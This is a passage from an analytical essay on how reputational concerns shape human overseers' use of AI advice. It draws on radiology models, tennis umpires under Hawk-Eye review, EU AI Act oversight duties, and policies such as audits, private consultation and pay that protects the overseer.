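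A hospital might achieve this by requiring a written explanation of each override. A radiologist who knows why the left place matters can explain it, while one who is only copying may reveal this in her explanation. The English negligence cases discussed earlier give doctors a similar reason to write down why they departed from a protocol. But the requirement changes nothing if the hospital accepts any plausible sentence.

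Checking decisions afterwards can also make it risky for less skilled radiologists to copy skilled ones by overriding the AI. After a comprehension difference, a less skilled radiologist who overrides the AI is wrong 68% of the time, compared with 3% for a skilled one, so a penalty for failed overrides would fall almost entirely on the copiers. Telling the evaluator the outcome without imposing a penalty is a weaker remedy, because a radiologist who cares only about reputation would still rather risk a wrong override than follow the AI and reveal that she is less skilled.

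### Missed evidence must be the main error

This argument assumes that people and AI mostly fail by overlooking things. If their only errors were false alarms, a skilled radiologist who saw nothing on the left would know that the patient was healthy, and no recommendation could change her mind, with or without reasons. Less skilled radiologists would imitate her by rejecting the recommendation either way, so hiding the reasons would withhold information without protecting them.

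The argument for hiding the AI's reasons is stronger when evidence is easy to miss than when it is easy to see. Examples of such tasks include searching a lung scan for small nodules or a long contract for a risky clause. By contrast, a hiring manager who has read a one-page CV is unlikely to believe that the AI spotted a job she overlooked, so she will interpret an unexplained disagreement as a difference of opinion.

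For hiding to help, the AI's reasons must also be less persuasive than a bare recommendation after a comprehension difference. In the model they are, because they show the radiologist that the AI also found nothing in the place she considers decisive, so she is unlikely to have missed a spot there. But the medical students who read GPT-4o's explanations moved further towards its answers. If a language model produces fluent arguments for whatever it recommends, hiding them could make all overseers less willing to follow its advice, including the skilled ones whose example protects the others.

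### Errors that overseers could no longer catch

An obvious objection to hiding the AI's reasons is that overseers need them to do their job of catching its mistakes. This problem is more serious in practice than in the model, because everyone in the model knows exactly how good the AI is.

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images the AI reads poorly, so it is right only 60% of the time about which place matters. Nobody has noticed, and radiologists respond to the AI's advice as before.

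| How often the AI chooses the place that matters | AI's reasons | Skilled radiologists' accuracy | Less skilled radiologists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Shown | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| 90% | Hidden | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| 60% | Shown | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| 60% | Hidden | 86.5% | 84.9% |

When radiologists see the AI's reasons, its decline does no damage. Skilled radiologists use the spots it finds but ignore its opinion about which place matters, and less skilled ones copy them. This protects patients when the AI's advice is bad, although the same behaviour wastes good advice in normal times.

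Hiding the reasons would also make the decline harder to detect. A skilled radiologist who could see the reasons would notice the AI choosing the wrong place on 40% of scans, up from 10%. If she saw only recommendations, she would disagree with the AI on 26% of scans, up from 22%, which she could easily put down to chance. Once the AI's comprehension falls below 67%, she should stop following its unexplained advice when she has seen a spot on the other side, but she has little way of knowing when it has fallen that far.

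### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, overseers of "high-risk" AI systems need to understand those systems to do their job. High-risk uses include hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and many medical devices. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must state the system's expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it.

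The European Commission's text of *Article 14* says that the system must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly using the tools available, and disregard, override or reverse that output. It also calls for overseers to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

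None of this plainly prohibits an AI that shows only a recommendation or a score. Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A radiologist can interpret a risk score to some extent if she knows how often such scores are right.

But if the system could easily display its reasons, it would be hard to defend withholding them to make overseers follow it more often. According to *Recital 72* of the law's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the transparency duty exists to address concerns about opaque and complex systems, and users should be able to understand how a system works and evaluate it. Hiding the reasons could also defeat the duty to let overseers detect anomalies, as the scanner example shows.

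These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them shortly before then. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review places AI used in employment and law enforcement in the earlier group and medical devices in the later one, so the rules should reach hiring software eight months before they reach most radiology software.

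The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. How much explanation counts as "appropriate" may therefore remain unclear for some time.

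### Flags without competing arguments

Li and colleagues defend what they call "strategic opacity" by arguing that an explanation is of little use if the overseer cannot risk acting on it. When the record shows that she consulted an AI and includes its reasons, changing her mind can look like an admission of poor judgment.

They think opacity is most useful where people have to disclose that they use AI. One of their examples is a New York City rule that requires employment agencies to announce in advance that they screen candidates with automated tools, and to name the qualifications and characteristics the tools assess. Candidates can learn from this notice what a tool assesses, but not why its assessment of a particular person differed from a recruiter's.

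As a compromise, Li and colleagues suggest that the AI provide "flags" that point to evidence, without a detailed argument that competes with the professional's own. A flag can correct an oversight without challenging the professional's expertise. Their model gives some support to this distinction. In it, a better AI makes the overseer's own comprehension more valuable when the AI corrects an oversight, but less valuable when the AI and the overseer disagree about interpretation.

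Flags alone, however, would not produce the accuracy gain of Proposition 3. If the AI marked every spot it found and made no recommendation, skilled radiologists would be right 98.0% of the time and less skilled ones 92.3%, the same as when it shows all its reasons. Less skilled radiologists would benefit only from the AI's attention, without its comprehension. Adding a recommendation would not help them. If the AI recommended a diagnosis of illness without flagging anything new on the left, the radiologist and the evaluator would both know that it had found nothing new there, and therefore that the recommendation reflected a comprehension difference.

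Flags are safer because radiologists would never rely on the AI's opinion about which place matters, so the confused AI in the scanner example would do no harm. For radiology, Li and colleagues also suggest a nearly opposite design, in which the AI reports an overall risk score and does not flag features that the doctor has already examined and dismissed. This design could produce the accuracy gain, but a confused AI could then do harm again.

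In the example, hiding the AI's reasons only when it disagrees with the radiologist's first diagnosis works better than always hiding them. When the AI disagrees, it gives only a recommendation, which every radiologist can still follow without loss of reputation. When it agrees, its reasons show the radiologist any spot she missed, so she can correct a mistake that she and the AI were both about to make.

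| What the AI shows | Skilled radiologists' accuracy | Less skilled radiologists' accuracy | Better than showing all reasons if the share of skilled is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its reasons | 98.0% | 92.3% | – |
| Flags only | 98.0% | 92.3% | No difference |
| Recommendation only | 95.1% | 93.7% | 33% |
| Reasons only when it agrees | 96.4% | 94.0% | 51% |

This design would also make a failing AI easier to notice. A skilled radiologist would still see the AI's reasons on the roughly 60% of scans that she and the AI both consider healthy, so she could tell if it began to look in the wrong place. But the design would withhold the reasons when she has to decide whether to override the AI, which is when Article 14 most clearly calls for her to be able to interpret its output.

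## Whether being judged makes overseers check more carefully

In the models so far, the overseer has a fixed amount of evidence, so concern for her reputation can affect only whether she follows the AI. In practice, she also decides how carefully to check each case before signing off. A radiologist who wants to seem skilled might spend longer on each scan, which would benefit her patients.

### Why uncertainty about ability makes people work

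The career concerns model that Holmstrom published in 1999 is largely about effort. A worker's output each year is

output = ability + effort + noise.

The employer sees only the output, and at the start neither side knows how able the worker is. The employer expects a certain amount of effort, subtracts it from the output, and treats the rest as evidence of ability. Extra effort therefore looks like ability and raises later wages. In equilibrium the employer expects this effort and doesn't mistake it for ability. But the worker still has to make it, because the employer would wrongly attribute a weaker result to low ability.

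The incentive fades as the employer learns. Suppose that ability is at first as uncertain as one year's noise. One more unit of output than expected then raises the wage in the second year by 1/2, in the third by 1/3, and in year s by 1/s, because each result is a smaller share of a longer record. For a ten-year career, and counting all years equally, one extra unit of effort brings these total wage gains:

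| Year in which she makes the effort | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in later wages | 1.93 | 1.43 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0 |

One unit of effort produces one unit of output. A wage gain above 1 therefore makes her work harder than the extra output justifies, and a gain below 1 makes her work too little. Part of the decline in the table occurs because she has fewer years left to earn the higher wage. But even in an endless career, her effort would approach zero as her ability became known, as long as she valued distant wages less than near ones.

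Holmstrom also shows that the incentive lasts if ability keeps changing, since the employer then never finishes learning how able the worker is. A new AI that changes which skills matter might have a similar effect and give an experienced radiologist a reason to prove their ability again.

### From working hard to checking an AI

Career concerns encourage checking only if the evaluator sees results that depend on it. Checking improves results only when the AI is wrong, and most checks confirm that it was right. Suppose a radiologist who checks carefully catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking every case raises accuracy to 87.5%. Over 100 cases, luck typically moves a score by about 4 percentage points, so a department head would probably notice the improvement. If the AI is right 95% of the time, checking raises accuracy to only 97.5%, and luck moves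 the score by about 2 points, so it would be hard to tell whether the radiologist was careful or lucky. A more accurate AI therefore makes each check less useful and also weakens the career incentive to check.

If the evaluator never learns the outcomes, careful checking may do nothing for an overseer's reputation. A radiologist who examines a scan for ten minutes and agrees with the AI leaves the same record as one who agrees without looking. If overrides impress the department head, a radiologist can also override the AI without looking. Holmstrom found that career motives can help or harm, depending on how closely the worker's interest in her reputation matches the firm's interest in profit.

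An overseer who checks more carefully should override more of the AI's errors and fewer of its correct answers, because she can better tell them apart. One who has only become more willing to override should override more of both. By this test, making Upwork workers' reliance on the AI visible changed their willingness to override but not the quality of their checking, although they spent slightly longer on their first answers.

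### Tennis umpires under review

The most detailed field evidence on effort comes from professional tennis. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024), first released as *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), examines what happened when umpires knew that a machine could overrule them in public. The machine was Hawk-Eye, a camera system that calculates where a ball bounced, with an average error of 3.6 mm. From March 2006, players at some top tournaments could challenge a call, and a large screen then showed Hawk-Eye's result to the stadium. Each player had two or three challenges per set and kept any that succeeded.

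Here the umpire calls the ball without advice, and the AI then corrects wrong calls. The umpire is therefore less like a radiologist who receives AI advice than like one whose finished reports are checked by a more accurate AI.

Review could make umpires careless, since Hawk-Eye will correct many of their mistakes, or more careful, since each correction is a public embarrassment. Hawk-Eye had recorded matches for television before players could challenge calls, so Almog and colleagues could compare umpires with and without review. They used 109 men's singles matches from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it. For the later matches, they used records of challenges to recover the umpires' original calls.

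The following error rates are for the umpires' calls before any correction. The rates for balls within 20 mm of the line are approximate, calculated from the paper's averages and estimated changes.

| Where the ball landed | Wrong calls without review | Wrong calls with review |
|---|---|---|
| Out, within 20 mm of the line | 25% | 34% |
| In, within 20 mm of the line | 40% | 36% |
| 20–100 mm from the line, either side | 9% | 7% |
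| All balls within 100 mm | 13.9% | 12.5% |

The umpires did not become careless. Almog and colleagues found that the overall error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8%, after adjusting for distance, speed and other features of the point and match, but this change is not statistically significant. The fall was clearer for shots during a rally (2.3 percentage points), while the error rate for serves did not change overall.

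Most of the improvement came from the machine's corrections, and at most a small part came from umpires taking greater care. Players challenged a little over 40% of the wrong calls, so only about 7% of close calls stayed wrong after review.

### More attention, or a different threshold

Umpires responded differently to balls very close to the line, calling 49% of them in, compared with 42.8% before. They wrongly stopped play less often but more often let it continue after a ball had landed out.

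Almog and colleagues attribute this to the rules for correcting mistakes. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge ends the point and the challenger rightly wins it. If the umpire wrongly calls it out, play has already stopped and can't resume from the same position. The umpire then has to choose between giving the challenger the point and having both players start it again, and either ruling may infuriate a player and the crowd. Review therefore made wrongly calling a ball out more unpleasant for umpires than wrongly calling it in.

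The paper's February 2025 version estimates the size of this cost with a model in which the umpire chooses how much attention to pay and how sure to be before calling a ball out. It uses calls made without review to measure how hard it is to judge a ball correctly, assumes that review did not change this difficulty, and calculates what cost of being overruled would explain the later calls. By this estimate, an overturned "out" call cost the umpire 37% more than the same mistake did before review, while an overturned "in" call cost about the same as before.

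The 37% applies only to mistakes that players challenged. They challenged about 45% of wrong "out" calls, so wrong "out" calls became about 17% worse on average. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an umpire should call a ball in when it is at least 50% likely to be in. The 17% increase lowers that threshold to 46%. A modest increase like this can change many calls on balls that are nearly impossible to judge.

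Almog and colleagues treat their estimate as a lower bound on the shame of being overruled, because an umpire may also feel relief that the right decision prevailed. Learning could also explain part of the shift toward calling balls in, because public corrections may have taught umpires that they called "out" too often. Without review, they called only 43% of the closest balls in, although 52% were in. The shift took more than a year to develop fully, which is consistent with both learning and growing caution. However, correcting a harmful bias should have reduced total errors on these balls, but they rose slightly.

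A revision from November 2026 adds evidence from within matches. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, umpires were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later balls "in" than after it had upheld one. Here too, the cause could be embarrassment or learning, since an overturned call reveals the mistake to both the public and the umpire.

The shift also looks less certain in the revision, which allows for similarity among calls at the same tournament. Only seven of the tournaments had no review. With this adjustment, the increase in errors on balls just outside the line is borderline significant (p = 0.052). The gap between this increase and the fall in errors on balls just inside the line remains significant (p = 0.034), but not when the comparison covers only tournaments observed under both systems (p = 0.15).

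The best evidence of greater effort comes from balls between 20 and 100 mm from the line, where looking harder can help. Errors on these balls fell by about 2 points for both serves and other shots. On the closest balls, umpires distinguished "in" from "out" about as well as before, so review seems to have changed their calls without helping them see the ball more accurately.

Career concerns in the strict sense were probably weak. Umpires who perform well are assigned to later rounds, but the tour did not use Hawk-Eye data to assess them during the period. Television viewers could already see Hawk-Eye's verdicts before players could challenge calls, so the change was that umpires could now be corrected on the spot, in front of everyone. The shift in errors was concentrated in the early rounds, where umpires tend to be less skilled. Almog and colleagues compare this with research in which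 less skilled radiologists are more anxious to avoid missed diagnoses.

### Less care with a better AI

A better AI can make the final decision less accurate if the overseer responds by no longer checking its advice. Suppose a check catches 60% of the AI's errors, and the overseer thinks it worth the effort only if it raises accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a check adds 6 points, so she checks and the final accuracy is 96%. If the AI improves to 92%, a check adds only 4.8 points, so she stops checking and the final accuracy falls to 92%.

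An overseer who stops checking has not made a mistake by her own standards, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the lost accuracy. A patient would disagree with that trade-off. If career concerns made her care 50% more about accuracy, she would keep checking until the AI was right more than 94.4% of the time. Career concerns can therefore delay this neglect if the evaluator can see how accurate she is, but they can't prevent it once the AI is so good that checks hardly ever change the result.

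Almog and colleagues cite two studies of other workplaces. Margolin, Reimer and Schaupp (2024) found signs that inexperienced football referees used real-time feedback as a safety net against wrong first decisions. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) found that many call-centre workers shirked less when their employer monitored them more. The experienced tennis umpires behaved more like the call-centre workers, perhaps because corrections to their calls were so public.

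Time spent on a case is a poor measure of care. Almog and colleagues note that the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment took significantly longer to decide when they saw the AI's predictions, yet on average they became no more accurate. They may have spent the extra time comparing the AI's opinion with their own instead of looking at the scan again. An experiment on effort would need to include cases in which the AI is wrong and measure whether overseers find the evidence against its advice.

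A hospital might have the same problem if it rewarded radiologists for spending longer on each scan. Radiologists could leave the image open without examining it, just as they could override the AI without a good reason.

### Skipping a test to look skilled

Being judged can also discourage checking if needing to check looks like a weakness. Dai and Singh (2020), in *Conspicuous by Its Absence*, model a diagnostic expert who can rely on her own judgment or order a test that is costly for the patient but reveals the patient's true condition. She knows her own ability and cares about both the patient and how able her peers think she is. *Conspicuous by Its Absence* counts AI tools as tests, along with conventional ones.

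Without the test, the skilled radiologist in the earlier examples is right 90% of the time and the less skilled one 60%. Suppose that taking the test is as bad for the patient as a 5% risk of a wrong diagnosis. Both radiologists should order it, because it removes a 10% risk of error by the skilled radiologist and a 40% risk by the other.

Now suppose that peers assume anyone who skips the test is skilled, and that each radiologist would accept a loss of up to 20 points to her patient to be thought skilled. A skilled radiologist skips the test because her patient loses only 5 points on balance, while a less skilled one orders it because her patient would otherwise lose 35. The peers' assumption is then correct, so they have no reason to change it, even though it harms the skilled radiologist's patients.

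| | Skilled | Less skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of error without the test | 10% | 40% |
| Patient's net loss if she skips it | 5 points | 35 points |
| Reputation is worth | 20 points | 20 points |
| Decision | Skips the test | Orders the test |

Medical Xpress (2020) likewise reports that less experienced and less well-trained doctors tend not to skip tests, because their patients would lose much more if they did. Unlike Weitzner's less skilled forecaster, the less skilled doctor cares about the patient, so she won't copy her skilled colleague by skipping the test. If her reputation mattered enough to outweigh a 35-point loss, she would skip it too, and skipping the test would no longer be evidence of skill.

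The distortion affects the radiologists whose judgment the hospital trusts most. It also makes the number of checks misleading, since the radiologist who orders the fewest may be the most skilled and may also be neglecting useful evidence. If the department head ranked radiologists by how rarely they asked for help, she would strengthen the incentive to skip checks.

The model's premise is plausible for AI. The clinicians surveyed at Johns Hopkins thought less of a physician who used generative AI only to verify a decision than of one who did not use it. But a doctor can't skip a test that runs automatically. The embolism software runs on every scan, so others can't infer anything about the radiologist from her use of it. She might still hesitate to ask a colleague for a second opinion after the AI disagreed with her.

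### When hidden reasons prompt a second look

Hiding an AI's reasons can lead an overseer to gather more evidence, even if nobody is judging her. Li and colleagues suggest that seeing the reasons lets her judge whether the recommendation makes sense without examining the evidence again. When she sees only the recommendation, examining the evidence again may be more useful to her.

They support this with a worked example in which the overseer cares about accuracy and the cost of checking but not about reputation. After hearing from the AI, she can pay to look at both places on the scan again, with the same chance of noticing a spot as the first time. The AI never detects a spot, so it always recommends "healthy". Its reasons show her only which place it treats as decisive.

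Suppose a radiologist notices half of all spots and correctly judges which place matters 97% of the time, while the AI does so 90% of the time. As before, 40% of patients are ill and 30% of scans have a meaningless spot. The radiologist has found nothing and thinks the patient is healthy. A second look helps if it reveals a spot in the place she considers decisive, so it helps more if the AI agrees with her about the place. It raises her expected accuracy by 12.4 percentage points if the AI agrees and by 8.8 if the AI chose the other place. If the AI doesn't show its reasons, she has to rely on the average gain, which is 12.0 points because the two agree 88% of the time.

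| Cost of a second look, in points of accuracy | If the AI shows its reasons | If it hides them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8.8 | Always looks again | Always looks again |
| 8.8 to 12.0 | Only if the AI chose the same place | Always looks again |
| 12.0 to 12.4 | Only if the AI chose the same place | Never looks again |
| Above 12.4 | Never looks again | Never looks again |

Li and colleagues prove that hiding the reasons increases both checking and accuracy over a range of costs, which in this case runs from 8.8 to 12.0 points. The additional looks all occur when the AI chose the other place. This happens on 12% of these scans, so average accuracy across these scans rises by about 1.1 points.

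If the cost is just above this range, hiding the reasons lowers accuracy by about 10.9 points, because the radiologist stops taking a second look at the 88% of scans where it would have been worth most. This happens only over a narrow range of costs, but the loss is ten times as large as the gain, so a hospital would need a good estimate of the cost of a second look.

The additional checks also bring less benefit than the effort they take. If the effort of a second look is equivalent to 10 points, the radiologist would skip it if she knew it would bring only 8.8. The hospital gains from making her look anyway only if it values accuracy more than she does, for example because she makes the effort while the patients benefit. The result also holds only for an AI that detects very little, but hospitals mostly buy these tools because they detect a lot.

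Career concerns could eliminate the benefit. If colleagues saw a second look as a sign of doubt, as peers see a test in Dai and Singh's model, looking again would also harm the radiologist's reputation. If that harm were worth 2.2 points, the total penalty for looking again would rise from 10 points to 12.2, and the radiologist who can't see the AI's reasons would go from always looking again to never doing so.

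## What the evaluator should be allowed to see

Withholding an AI's reasons from the overseer could conflict with the EU AI Act. A hospital could instead limit what a radiologist's department head sees, or change how a failed decision affects the radiologist's pay.

### Results and decisions

Prat cites a 1979 proof by Holmstrom that extra information about an employee never harms an employer who can base a contract on it. Career concerns arise where no such contract exists, so the proof does not show that an evaluator can only gain from seeing more.

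An example from Prat's paper shows how decisions can get worse when the evaluator sees more. The example doesn't involve AI, but it can be applied to medical diagnosis. Suppose half of the patients are ill and half of the radiologists are skilled, though no radiologist knows whether she is. Skilled radiologists recognise every ill patient but can only guess about healthy ones. Less skilled radiologists always guess. If radiologists report their own impressions, they are right 62.5% of the time on average.

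If the department head expects honest reports and sees both the diagnosis and the truth, the radiologist's reputation becomes:

| Diagnosis | Patient was ill | Patient was healthy |
|---|---|---|
| "Ill" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "Healthy" | 0 | 0.50 |

Saying "ill" is never worse for her reputation and sometimes much better, so she says it even when the patient looks healthy to her. In equilibrium, the diagnoses no longer depend on what radiologists see. Accuracy falls to 50%, and the head learns nothing about anyone's skill. If the head saw only whether each diagnosis was right, a radiologist's reputation would be 0.6 after a correct diagnosis and 0.4 after a wrong one. She would then report her impression, accuracy would stay at 62.5%, and the head would learn something about her skill.

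Prat concludes that seeing the consequences of a decision helps the evaluator, while seeing the decision itself can do harm. The main results still hold when experts know something about their own skill, although their incentive to conform is weaker. Almog's Upwork experiment fits this distinction. The evaluator saw accuracy in every condition, and workers' final answers became less accurate when they knew the evaluator would also see their reliance on the AI. But the Upwork workers moved away from the AI, whereas Prat's experts do what people expect of an able expert.

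Making decisions visible can also change how much an overseer learns before deciding. *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise* (Bar-Isaac, 2012) finds that when others can see an agent's choice of project, the agent favours certain types of project. The agent gathers more information if the results of the favoured projects depend heavily on it, and less if they do not. By the same logic, if visibility pushes a radiologist towards always following the AI, she has little reason to study the scan, because her own reading no longer affects the diagnosis.

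Fox and Van Weelden (2012) show in *Costly transparency* that seeing results can also leave the evaluator worse off when some errors do more harm than others. Knowing that the evaluator will learn the result can push an expert towards the answer most likely to be correct, which may not be the best one.

Suppose a missed clot does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a clot. If a false alarm does one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.8 from reporting a clot and 1.8 from reporting none, so she should report one. But "no clot" has an 80% chance of being right. If skilled and less skilled radiologists differ mainly in how often they are right, a department head who checks every result gives her a reason to report no clot, despite the greater expected harm. The hospital could weight errors by harm when it calculates her bonus, but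 it cannot apply those weights to the head's opinion of her skill, which depends on whether skilled or less skilled radiologists tend to make each error, not on how much the patient suffers.

Fox and Van Weelden add that when one answer is very likely from the start and seeing the consequences does help, the evaluator does better still by seeing only the consequences and not the action, which is also what Prat would hide.

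### Consulting the AI in private

In Weitzner's model, showing the AI's advice only to the forecaster solves the problem, because the manager then has to judge the forecaster by accuracy alone. In the main forecasting example, average accuracy would rise from 77.5% to 82.5%, the level reached when the advice is used efficiently.

Weitzner doubts that a firm could keep the advice private. Other people usually build the AI and need to see its output to improve it, and the firm may promise privacy but later look at the advice to find out who is skilled. This temptation would probably be strong. If everyone uses the AI efficiently, only skilled forecasters override it, and they do so in 30% of cases. A manager who secretly checked ten forecasts per person could therefore identify 97% of the skilled forecasters with certainty. Once forecasters suspected these checks, they would start overriding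 again, and overrides would no longer be good evidence of skill.

The other doubt is that the firm may not want the policy even if it could enforce it, because keeping the advice private makes skill harder to detect. With the AI's help, less skilled forecasters are right 75% of the time instead of 60%, so their results look more like those of skilled colleagues. After seeing twenty forecasts from a skilled forecaster, the manager would typically have raised the odds that the forecaster is skilled from even to only about 4 to 1. If the manager had also seen the AI's advice, the odds would have passed 50 to 1. The firm gets better forecasts now but takes longer to learn whom to promote.

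Reputational concerns would also ease if the people who use an AI were in charge of developing it, but Weitzner notes that most company treasurers know little about deep learning.

Li and colleagues get a weaker result in their Proposition EC.6, because their evaluator never learns who was ill. They compare a department head who sees everything with one who sees only the final diagnosis. Both kinds of radiologist see the AI's reasons. Showing the head only the final diagnosis improves accuracy but does not fully restore it, because the diagnoses still carry information about skill.

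The proof requires meaningless spots to be as common as illness, so this variant of the earlier scan example gives both a probability of 45%. Radiologists and the AI each detect half of all spots. The AI correctly identifies which place matters 90% of the time, less skilled radiologists do so 87% of the time, and skilled ones always do. If radiologists used the AI efficiently, skilled ones would diagnose illness in 33.8% of patients and less skilled ones in 38.3%, because less skilled radiologists would also act on spots in the place the AI identifies as decisive.

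If the head sees only diagnoses, a less skilled radiologist who wants to pass as skilled must match skilled radiologists' lower rate of ill diagnoses. To do this, she has to call about 4.6% of patients healthy when she should call them ill. She can choose the most doubtful patients, whose chance of illness is 52%, because nobody sees which ones she chooses. If the head sees everything, she copies skilled radiologists' response to comprehension differences, as before. She again calls 4.6% of patients healthy when she should call them ill, but these patients' chance of illness is 65%. Her accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points when the head sees only diagnoses and by 1.3 points when the head sees everything.

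Li and colleagues assume that when several equilibria are possible, less skilled radiologists settle on the one in which they lose the least accuracy. If the head saw only whether each diagnosis was right, the remaining 0.2 points would also disappear, because less skilled radiologists would have only accuracy to match.

Almog's experiment tested a similar policy. Hiding reliance on AI from the evaluator while showing accuracy raised final accuracy by 2.7 points, whereas reassuring the evaluator about the workers' quality did not help.

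Keeping the AI's recommendation private has a different effect on people who follow it to protect themselves from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who can't show that the AI recommended release can't point to the recommendation to reduce their share of the blame. Hiding the recommendation would therefore reduce over-compliance, but in Kentucky it might also have removed the protection that seems to have made judges more willing to release people.

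### Revealing whether decisions were correct

Li and colleagues' Proposition EC.5 covers an overseer who cares about both reputation and accuracy. When the AI shows its reasons, telling the evaluator the correct answer afterwards never lowers accuracy and can raise it.

In the original scan example, a less skilled radiologist who copies her skilled colleagues and resists the AI after a comprehension difference is wrong 68% of the time. If the head never learns the answer, her reputation is 0.11 when all her less skilled colleagues also resist. If the head does learn it, her reputation is 0.28 when she is right but below 0.01 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.09. This makes resisting less attractive, so fewer of the less skilled radiologists do it.

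How much this helps depends on the weight she gives to reputation. At a weight of 50%, she values a percentage point of reputation as much as one of accuracy.

| Weight on reputation | Resists the AI, correct answer hidden | Resists the AI, correct answer revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 4% |
| 60% | 38% | 16% |
| 70% | 66% | 43% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% |

The policy stops working when the weight on reputation reaches about 80%, meaning she values reputation roughly four times as much as accuracy. It fails because following the AI still reveals that she is less skilled, even if the AI turns out to be right, while resisting leaves her a small chance of passing as skilled. Li and colleagues prove that if career concerns are strong enough and skilled overseers are rare enough, hiding the AI's reasons still improves accuracy even though the evaluator learns the correct answer.

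In Weitzner's model, the manager always learns the result, but less skilled forecasters still override too often. So following up on results helps most when overseers already care a good deal about being right. Following up also takes effort, since a hospital would usually need a panel of specialists or a search of later records to establish the correct answer.

### Recording a first opinion

Asking overseers for an opinion before the AI gives its advice stops the AI from shaping their first reading. It also shows who can judge cases unaided, but it reveals who changed their mind after seeing the advice.

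In the forecasting example, recording the forecaster's first opinion would eliminate the benefit of the AI. Without that record, a less skilled forecaster who follows the AI looks like someone who agreed with it all along. If the manager can see that she switched, he knows she is less skilled, because skilled forecasters never switch. She would therefore always keep her own answer, and average accuracy would fall to 75%, the same as without the AI.

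Weitzner considers a related policy, in which the firm withholds the AI's advice until the forecaster has committed to a final answer. Everyone then forecasts honestly, but without help, so accuracy is again 75%. The manager could choose between the forecaster's answer and the AI's, but would not know from one forecast whether this forecaster was worth following. Weitzner concludes that delaying the advice does worse than letting forecasters see it and sometimes misuse it.

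That conclusion applies to a single decision. Over many decisions, unaided forecasts are the fastest way to find out who is skilled, and a manager could then follow the skilled forecasters and use the AI in place of the others. The table compares the policies in the forecasting example, with the result known in every case. The odds shown are those a skilled forecaster would typically reach after twenty forecasts, starting from even odds.

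| What the manager sees | Accuracy of forecasts | Odds that she is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice and final forecast | 77.5% | More than 50 to 1 |
| Final forecast only | 82.5% | About 4 to 1 |
| First opinion, AI's advice and final forecast | 75% | About 90 to 1 |
| Final forecast, made before the AI's advice arrives | 75% | About 90 to 1 |
| First opinion only | 82.5% | About 90 to 1 |

The last policy does best on both measures. The company uses the final forecasts, but the manager who sets pay sees only the first opinions and how accurate they were. This gives forecasters a strong incentive to make their first opinions accurate. Their final forecasts cannot affect their reputation, so even a slight wish to be right makes them use the AI efficiently.

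This policy would require keeping the final forecasts from the manager, who would be tempted to look at them. It would also reward unaided judgment, which matters less if the AI is always available. A forecaster who put all her effort into the first opinion might give the final one little thought. A hospital could reduce that risk by having someone else check final diagnoses, as long as that person had no say in promotions.

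### Auditing overrides

An audit can lead to a penalty for failed overrides, which deters less skilled overseers most because their overrides fail more often.

In the forecasting example, efficient use is possible when the penalty for a failed override is between about 1 and about 3.25 on the reputation scale. If managers expect efficient use, one override gives a forecaster a reputation of 1, and a penalty below about 1 would not stop less skilled forecasters from overriding to gain that reputation. This minimum is as large as the whole difference in reputation between a forecaster who is certainly skilled and one who is certainly less skilled. If the penalty is above about 3.25, skilled forecasters also stop overriding, and the company loses the judgment it hired them for.

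In this example, a small fine would therefore be too weak a penalty, while the threat of dismissal could be too strong. A company would have trouble setting the penalty if it did not know how much its staff cared about reputation. It would also need to tell failed overrides from successful ones.

Another problem with auditing only overrides is that a radiologist is safe whenever she follows the AI, even if she hasn't looked at the scan. Li and colleagues' point that audits make skilled decisions harder to copy holds only if the auditor judges whether the override was well founded. The auditor could apply the same test to a random sample of cases in which the radiologist agreed with the AI, so that the radiologist would have to be able to defend those decisions too.

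Reviewing mismatches need not take much time. The radiology system that looked for AI findings nobody had opened sent very few studies to manual review, and more than half of the reviews found a missed diagnosis. This supports using reviews to protect patients, though it did not test how audits change radiologists' incentives.

### Pay that protects the overseer

The most direct remedy is to make reputation irrelevant to pay. Weitzner shows that a long-term wage independent of performance would allow efficient use of the AI. A forecaster paid this way would have no reason to prefer one answer to another, so the firm might add some company shares to give her a small stake in being right.

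Weitzner gives several reasons why firms rarely offer these contracts. Courts may not enforce them, and an employee who turns out to be skilled can leave after a year for a better offer. A wage that ignores skill also appeals most to less skilled forecasters, so the firm could end up hiring only them.

Such a wage could also weaken effort. Prat describes a model by Canice Prendergast in which employees bias their reports towards what they think the boss already believes. Pay that doesn't depend on the report makes them fully honest, but they then do as little work as possible. A hospital that protected its radiologists from every judgment would lose whatever extra checking their career concerns produce.

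A narrower form of protection covers only failures. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, study an adviser who recommends either a safe project or a risky one. She doesn't know her own ability and is too cautious, because only a risky project can visibly fail. Paying her after a failure is a cheaper remedy than a bonus for success.

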